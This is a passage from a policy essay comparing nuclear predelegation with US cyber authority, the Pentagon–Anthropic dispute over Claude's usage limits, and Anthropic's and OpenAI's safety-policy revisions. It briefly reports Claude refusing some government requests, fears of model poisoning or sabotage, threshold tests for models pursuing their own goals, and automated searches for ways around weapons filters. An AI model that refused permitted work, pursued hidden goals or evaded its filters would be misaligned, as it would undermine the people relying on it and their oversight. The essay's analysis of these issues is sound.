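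Trump's second administration wanted to go further. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited anonymous sources who said officials planned to re-examine the 2018 memorandum. One person familiar with the officials' thinking said they meant to "take off the kid gloves". The March 2026 national strategy called for expanding offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). Neither report describes a completed revision of the memorandum.

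On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a separate memorandum that will let vetted private contractors spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups under government direction, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The administration had wanted to give the military more freedom to act, but it put tighter controls on this program in one respect. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security each choose one of the program's two directors, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* adds that contractors need the government's express written approval before an operation that disrupts or damages a target's systems.

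### Did slow review block useful operations?

Former officials say the delegation sped up decisions. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate aide who helped write the 2018 legislation, told CyberScoop that decisions had come very slowly before it. Gary Corn, who was Cyber Command's top lawyer until 2019, called the memorandum key to its success. He said that requiring "case-by-case determinations" by the National Security Council would undermine the purpose of delegating, though he did not object to notifying other countries in every case. Representative Mike Gallagher argued in a May 2022 statement published by WisPolitics that the memorandum gave the military the speed and agility to deter adversaries such as Russia.

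None of these statements includes an example of an operation that slow review prevented, the number of operations before and after 2018, or the average time to approval. The annual reports to Congress should allow at least a rough count for recent years, but the secretary decides how highly to classify them. The public evidence that operations became faster and more frequent is therefore mostly testimony from people who supported the change. They were in a position to know, but several had helped to create the policy or worked under it.

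Review also may not always cause much delay. Feaver and Geers cite Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that sophisticated cyber attacks take months or years of preparation. Other departments could review a plan during that time. This would not help if a target appeared suddenly or Cyber Command was about to lose access to an enemy network. Those cases justify a delegation for time-sensitive operations, which is how Ney described the memorandum.

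Critics thought the Pentagon's emphasis on speed neglected other interests. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, warned that another country might see an operation as a violation of its sovereignty, and that other governments would probably claim the right to conduct similar operations. He wanted broader and more senior review as these risks increased. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that many allies had long been unhappy with American operations and that France was among the unhappiest. Intelligence agencies worried that an operation passing through a third country's networks could interfere with spying there.

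Lin would set the approval level for a cyber operation by its likely effects, rather than send every operation to the White House or leave them all to the Pentagon. Those effects can range from barely noticeable to strategically important. For example, he would require the president's explicit approval for any operation that could affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons. The 2018 memorandum reportedly also reserves some decisions for the president, but Lin wanted the government to say more publicly about which ones.

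### The predictions of 2017 and the outcome

Feaver and Geers were wrong to expect that predelegation would probably stay defensive, though they warned that it might not. The emergency authority of 2012 fitted their prediction, but the 2018 memorandum extended predelegation to offensive operations within about a year of their chapter. They were right that political leaders would want to keep control of the most dangerous decisions.

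They had treated the lower stakes of cyber attacks mainly as an argument against predelegation, because a country that can survive an attack has less need to prepare its response in advance. But lower stakes also make a mistaken order easier to tolerate. This seems to have mattered, because officials have said that the operations the president delegated were supposed to stay below the level of serious harm.

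The number of decisions probably mattered too. Corn's complaint about case-by-case approval makes most sense if Cyber Command needed approval for many operations, and a policy of daily activity would soon overwhelm a committee of senior officials. But officials publicly justified the delegation by the need for speed in individual operations, and without figures on the backlog before 2018, it is impossible to say whether speed or volume mattered more.

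## The Pentagon's missile-attack scenario and Anthropic's usage limits

The agencies that lost influence over cyber operations in 2018 all belonged to the US government. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a similar argument with a private company, Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI model Claude for two purposes. Officials answered with a scenario in which a missile is heading for the United States and there is no time to ask the company's permission.

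### The two restrictions and the Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits that followed. These terms applied to customers' use of the model and were separate from Anthropic's scaling policy, which covers how the company develops and releases its models.

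*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports the reasons Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for each limit. He said current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human involvement. On surveillance, he warned that AI could combine location records, browsing histories and other innocuous data into a detailed picture of any American's life.

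Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model already running on military systems. In nuclear terms, the Pentagon had custody of the model, and Anthropic had only a contractual right to object to some uses.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

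Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomous weapons. Amodei pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). A promise to obey the law therefore would not have ruled out everything Anthropic wanted to prevent.

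### Conflicting accounts of Amodei's answer

Albergotti (2026) first reported the missile scenario, which he dated to early December 2025, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense.

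*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a *Washington Post* account carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the meeting to January 2026 and describes a hypothetical attack with an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defense official characterized Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defense.

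Michael has since given two accounts under his own name. On a podcast in March, he described a scenario in which he had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic had replied, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that," according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Later that month, he stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's limits. The passage the court quotes does not mention a missile.

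The declaration is the best evidence for the December date. None of these accounts cites a recording or transcript, so what Amodei said remains in dispute. Anthropic may have suggested a call at first and offered a written exception later, although the company's denial contradicts this. But Michael's podcast account confirms that Anthropic offered an exception for missile defense before the talks broke down, which is the point that matters most for the contract.

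### From a missile to every lawful use

A rule that required a phone call to Anthropic in the last 90 seconds of a missile's flight would be absurd, because nobody would have time to explain the situation and wait for an answer.

But such a call would probably have changed little. Anthropic's limits were contract terms, so the military could have used the model and argued about the contract afterwards. If Claude had refused the task because of its training, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement model, which it could not have done during a phone call.

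The two sides could have agreed on an exception long before any attack, because the military would need time to build and test a missile defense system around an AI model. In 1956, Eisenhower authorized air defense forces in advance to use nuclear weapons against approaching bombers. A written exception for missile defense would also be a narrow permission for a foreseeable emergency, though it would come from a supplier rather than a superior.

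Michael objected that one exception would lead to another. When he raised a drone swarm, Anthropic offered an exception for that too. He then concluded that exceptions would not work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Another Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Feaver and Geers had similarly warned that narrow conditions for nuclear predelegation may not cover the crisis that occurs. An officer who found a gap in the exceptions during a battle might still have to make the phone call.

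This is the Pentagon's best argument, but Anthropic could address it without permitting every lawful use. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two years, so the two sides could have updated the exceptions at each renewal. They could also have written an exception for a category of uses, such as systems that only destroy incoming missiles and drones. Anthropic said its proposed language covered "missile defense and similar uses", which suggests it was already considering exceptions by category.

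Michael rejected that approach in an email, writing that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. The line can be hard to draw, since the same software might guide either kind. Yet he relied on a similar distinction on the podcast when he argued that an autonomous response to a missile would carry little risk "because it's in space". He also said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, and a contract could have used similar levels.

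The missile scenario is no reason to drop the limit on surveillance, because an incoming missile does not make it urgent to collect information about Americans. Michael complained separately that Anthropic did not want the military to use its AI to "bulk-collect public information on people."

The general permission would have been simpler, because no officer would have had to check a list of exceptions. But it would also have expanded whenever Congress, the courts or the government's own lawyers took a broader view of what was lawful, and Anthropic would have had no further say. A badly written compromise could have had much the same effect. Anthropic said the Pentagon's final offer contained "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*).

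### Dependence on one supplier

Michael also worried about whether the software would work. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the operation had used the model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the question as routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael imagined a future raid in which the software failed or "some refusal happened", leaving soldiers at risk. At the time, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified work.

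This was a reasonable worry. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

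But permission for all lawful uses would not stop a model from crashing or refusing a request. The military would need thorough testing and a second supplier. Michael himself said he wanted several companies on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

He also warned that a developer could secretly "poison the model". In a March 17 declaration, he told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. The court noted that many other suppliers of military software could hide something in an update. It added that the Pentagon tested each new Claude model and decided when to deploy it.

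### The government's authority and the supplier's terms

The Pentagon based its argument about legitimacy on civilian control of the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company. If civilian leaders have "the right to be wrong", as the former defense secretaries' letter put it, a supplier should not be able to overrule them on a lawful operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

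Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that it could set terms for its own product, especially for a task it believed the product could not do safely. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits "reasonable" and said that models like Claude were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. He might have been expected to side with the Pentagon, because he had led Project Maven, the military AI project that Google abandoned after its employees protested.

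Anthropic's claim is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, and soldiers or civilians could die if a customer ignores its warnings. Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was that the law had not kept up with AI, which is a judgment about public policy. It also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A Lawfare essay that Albergotti cites argued that Congress should set these rules, instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling" between a defense secretary and a chief executive.

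Both sides could have kept the rights they claimed if the Pentagon had bought its AI elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recommended canceling the contract. Anthropic's refusal could work somewhat like a veto while Claude was the only model on classified systems, but once the Pentagon had other suppliers, the refusal would limit only what it could do with Claude.

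### Penalties, court rulings and replacement contracts

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one labeled his company a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

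Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. He formalized the supply chain designation on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

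The alleged phone call became part of the official case against Anthropic. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had increased when the company demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to the December 4 conversation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits. Michael's memorandum also cited the limits themselves, the company's statements to the press and its question about the Maduro raid.

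Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court suspended the penalties in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also held that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because they had shown no urgent reason to skip this step.

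The federal appeals court in Washington viewed the urgency differently. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld that designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the need to act quickly justified designating Anthropic before hearing from it. The majority also held that this law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly, does not require a hostile motive. These judges were more worried about updates than the California court had been, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and the military cannot keep using old ones forever.

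The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

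Neither ruling gives Anthropic a right to keep selling to the military on its own terms. Even the California court said the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. The cases are about how far the government may go in punishing a company that refuses its terms.

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Michael said in March that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, though some were still preparing their systems for classified work. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. Nolan reports that OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but also that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees he would seek the same two limits as Anthropic. Ma describes the resulting deal as similar to the one Anthropic had. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

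The government did not cut Anthropic off completely either. By mid-April, while the California court's order was blocking some of the penalties, White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company on its new model, Mythos. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

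## Safety rules that loosen when rivals move ahead

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the promise on February 24, 2026, the same day Hegseth gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". It cited competition among AI developers, not the dispute with the Pentagon, as the reason.

This is a case of competitive urgency, since Anthropic's worry was that if it stopped, less careful companies would get ahead.

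### The pause commitment and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that no company had published such a framework before and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

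The promise had an exception from the start. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it said it would also invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

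An exception for a global emergency had become one for ordinary competition in thirteen months. Eisenhower's advance authorization widened similarly between 1956 and 1957, from shooting down bombers to defending American forces abroad. But Anthropic apparently never used its exception, since it said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

However, Anthropic's models were getting close to one of the old thresholds. According to Williams and Freund, it applied to any model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly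 difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

The timing fits one of Anthropic's explanations for the rewrite. As Williams and Freund summarize it, a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so obliges it to take very burdensome measures. The timing also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic removed a limit because it was about to reach it. In Anthropic's favor, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6 the day it announced its finding.

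### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic had described earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) no longer contains that commitment. Instead, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

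Some of the hardest measures moved to the second list. The old policy had promised much stronger security for future models, meant to stop even foreign governments from stealing them. Version 3.0 makes this an industry-wide recommendation, which weakens Anthropic's promises about future models. The company kept the protections it already had, including filters to keep its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

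In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report has to explain why the company thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that are public but "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

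Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Its obligations depend on its rivals under both rules, but under the old one it needed a reason to relax its safeguards.

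The new policy still allows a pause, and in April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could stop development whenever it thought this appropriate. But a company hardly needs a policy to have that discretion, and the earlier promise mattered because it removed some of it.

### Who can block a decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2. The policy gives roles to the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The trust's members, according to Anthropic (2026), are independent of the company's managers and investors and own no shares in the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris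 Stubbs to the trust* that the trust controls the company's board.

| | Ordinary risk report | Report in which comparison with rivals plays a major role | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve it and make the final decision | Must approve | Propose it |
| Board | Informed after the decision | Must approve, so can block | Must approve, so can block |
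| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed after the decision | Must approve, so can block | Consulted |
| Outside reviewers | Comment in some cases | Comment in some cases | No role |

Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release. The officer's approval could work as an internal veto, but the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

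Outside reviewers can comment on Anthropic's reports but cannot block anything. Anthropic has to use a reviewer only if a report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it and has about 30 days to comment, so the comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier and may eventually require this.

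The old policy divided authority in much the same way. The chief executive and the officer made the final decision on whether a model could go ahead, and the board and the trust were entitled to know what they decided. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Williams and Freund would have liked the new version to require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

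The board did lose one power, but in the October 2024 revision rather than in 2026. Anthropic had planned for the board to approve its tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, but dropped the plan because its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. The same revision lengthened the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six, after staff found that three months left them too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Both changes responded to how often decisions had to be made, not to competition, and the first is a small but direct example of an approver losing its role because the work moved too fast.

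Anthropic can also change the rules quickly. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and it only has to publish a new one by the day it takes effect. Some changes increased oversight, such as the powers over outside reviews that the trust gained in April. But in July Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

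The board could remove the trust's right to block a risk report by amending the policy, which requires only consulting the trust. The trust could respond by using its control over the board, though that would take longer than refusing to approve a report. Kahn expects Anthropic's planned public share sale to put increasing pressure on this unusual structure.

### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.4 has an appendix with three commitments that depend on what other developers do:

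- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the leading developers are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work if necessary.
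- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither commitment to delay covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, the company promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

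The commitments to delay also start at a very high level of capability. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress in the field. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

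Anthropic judges whether any of these conditions holds. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its "best judgment". A company is bound to know little about its rivals' unreleased models, and because the conditions refer to "clear evidence" and "strong evidence", doubt usually counts against a delay. For example, Anthropic has no obligation to wait if it is unsure whether a competitor is close behind.

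### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version has a clause that resembles Anthropic's old exception. If another developer creates or releases a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for that capability.

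Before lowering its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI makes all these judgments itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. No outside body has to agree that the rival's safeguards are worse, although the public acknowledgment would give the rival a chance to object.

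OpenAI's clause has no expiry date and does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Anthropic's current arrangement is tighter in this respect. If Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals, it must explain them again in each new risk report, including what it knows about competitors' models and how this affected its decision. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve each report. The history of nuclear predelegation suggests that a permission is safer if it must be justified every few months than if it lasts until someone thinks to withdraw it.

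OpenAI may change or drop its clause. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### How far this resembles predelegation

Predelegation needs a superior who gives permission and a subordinate who receives it, but Anthropic made and ended its pause commitment on its own. Although the public could complain, the policy never gave anyone outside the company the right to block a model release. After the commitment ended, the same two people still made the final decision. They had fewer fixed rules to follow, but no second approver had been removed.

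Anthropic now needs more people's approval to accept a risk when its main reason is that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. The decision then goes to the board and the trust as well as the two executives. By contrast, a nuclear commander with advance authority could act alone when time was short. The extra approval makes sense because competition seldom requires an answer within minutes, so a board has time to meet.

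The requirement has two weak points. First, someone must judge whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. Second, the approval applies to risk reports, which do not accompany every new model. Anthropic can start using a powerful model internally between reports and explain its decision afterwards. If several models arrive between two reports, the board and the trust may be approving an account of what the company has already done.

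The comparison with predelegation works better for the conditions for loosening the rules. Like Eisenhower's staff, the companies had to describe in advance a situation they could only partly foresee, and they let the party that would want to act decide whether it had arrived. Eisenhower, however, was limiting what other people could do in his name, and as their superior he could question the wording. No government official has that kind of authority over Anthropic's policy.

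### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic justifies dropping the commitment by pointing out that the danger from AI depends on all developers together. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

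This argument holds only if rivals are close enough to take the lead during the pause, their safeguards are worse, and Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than its models do harm. Dario Amodei defended that last point in an October 2026 reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company's strategy had always been to raise standards across the industry by example, and that this was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

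Critics reply that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is valuable only when rivals keep going, which is the situation the commitment was meant for. If every rival had good safeguards and was willing to wait, a pause would put Anthropic at little disadvantage, and it would hardly need to promise one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for.

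The old exception complicates both positions. Since October 2024, it had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, so Anthropic did not need to drop the commitment to avoid falling behind a reckless competitor. Critics were also wrong if they thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund believe many people did think so, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

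Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favorably. They compare it with two things Anthropic could have done had it left its promise to pause in place. It could have paused and fallen behind, though they had already thought it unlikely ever to pause. Or it could have used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the existing risk even if they added a lot. They would rather a company openly drop a promise than keep one it will not follow.

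They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas the company will attract less attention if it discloses a high risk in a report and explains why it is going ahead. A pause would also have been a credible warning from a company with a lot to lose, and might have persuaded others to act. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the risk reports. They also say Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

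The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic's argument has a serious weakness as a guide for a single company. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably think they are. If they all reason this way, none of them pauses, even those that would prefer that everyone did.

A company might have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, despite the argument that ended the open-ended promise. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, after signs that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and it still released the model on September 3. This suggests that a leading developer can stop briefly without losing its position, though it doesn't show what would happen if a company stopped for a year.

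Williams and Freund draw a different conclusion from Anthropic's reasoning. They argue that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would make all of them stop. They thought its efforts in early 2026 fell short.

### Employees ask for an outside brake

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that research deliberately.

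A letter signed by AI company staff asks the US government for the means to slow AI development in case a slowdown is needed. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported more than 1,100 signatures on July 28, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers include Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, overstates the request by describing the letter as urging the government to slow AI development.

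In the nuclear and cyber cases, the people who wanted to act usually complained that too many others had to agree. Forrestal wanted the bombs out of civilian hands, and according to Bolton, the Pentagon wanted no oversight of its cyber operations. Amodei, who shares the final decision on Anthropic's models with the Responsible Scaling Officer, asked for something that could one day restrain him. This supports the company's claim that it would accept limits if they also applied to its rivals.

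The statement is weaker evidence about what its signers would do today. A company gives up nothing by asking for tools that do not yet exist, and the statement does not commit any employer to wait for them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote in a comment that he would like the developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would have made it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

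Pachocki (2026) went further in September in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website. He recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quotes Pachocki's conclusion that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Pachocki expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

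His warning has some weight because he was criticizing his own company as well as the others, and he knows what its unreleased models can do. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before his essay appeared. On the day of the essay, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves.

Pachocki also differed from Anthropic on whether a company should stop alone. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) paraphrase, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that this would not be enough without international coordination to enforce safety standards. An essay by a chief scientist is not company policy, and it gives no one the power to hold OpenAI to what he wrote. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports joint action by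 developers, together with government measures to change their incentives. It promises concrete proposals for pacing development "soon".

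## Frequent model updates and OpenAI's release reviews

Even a developer with no rivals could produce models faster than its reviewers can test them. OpenAI's record is a reasonable place to look for this problem because the company updates its models often and several bodies have had some power to stop its releases.

### An invented example of review capacity

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer finishes a candidate model every 7 days and has two review teams, each of which takes 21 days to complete a full review. If the first candidate arrives on the first day and both teams are free, 13 candidates arrive within 90 days but only 7 reviews finish. On day 90, two more reviews are under way and four candidates are waiting. The wait also grows, from none for the first two candidates to 42 days for the thirteenth.

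None of these decisions is an emergency, and any single review would be easy to schedule. The developer has four ways to clear the backlog.

| Choice | Smallest change that lets reviews keep up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | A third team | The developer has to find and pay qualified people |
| Shorter reviews | 14 days instead of 21 | Reviewers miss problems that take longer to find |
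| Slower releases | One candidate every 10.5 days | Users wait for improvements, and rivals may gain |
| Advance approval of a class of updates | One candidate in three skips full review | Someone may put a dangerous update in the exempt class |

The last choice is a standing delegation if it has no expiry date. If the reviewers agree that changes to a model's tone do not need their approval, the developer then decides whether each new update changes only tone. This can be sensible, since a team that spends three weeks on a trivial fix has less time for a new model. But it works only if the developer classifies the updates honestly and someone checks the classifications.

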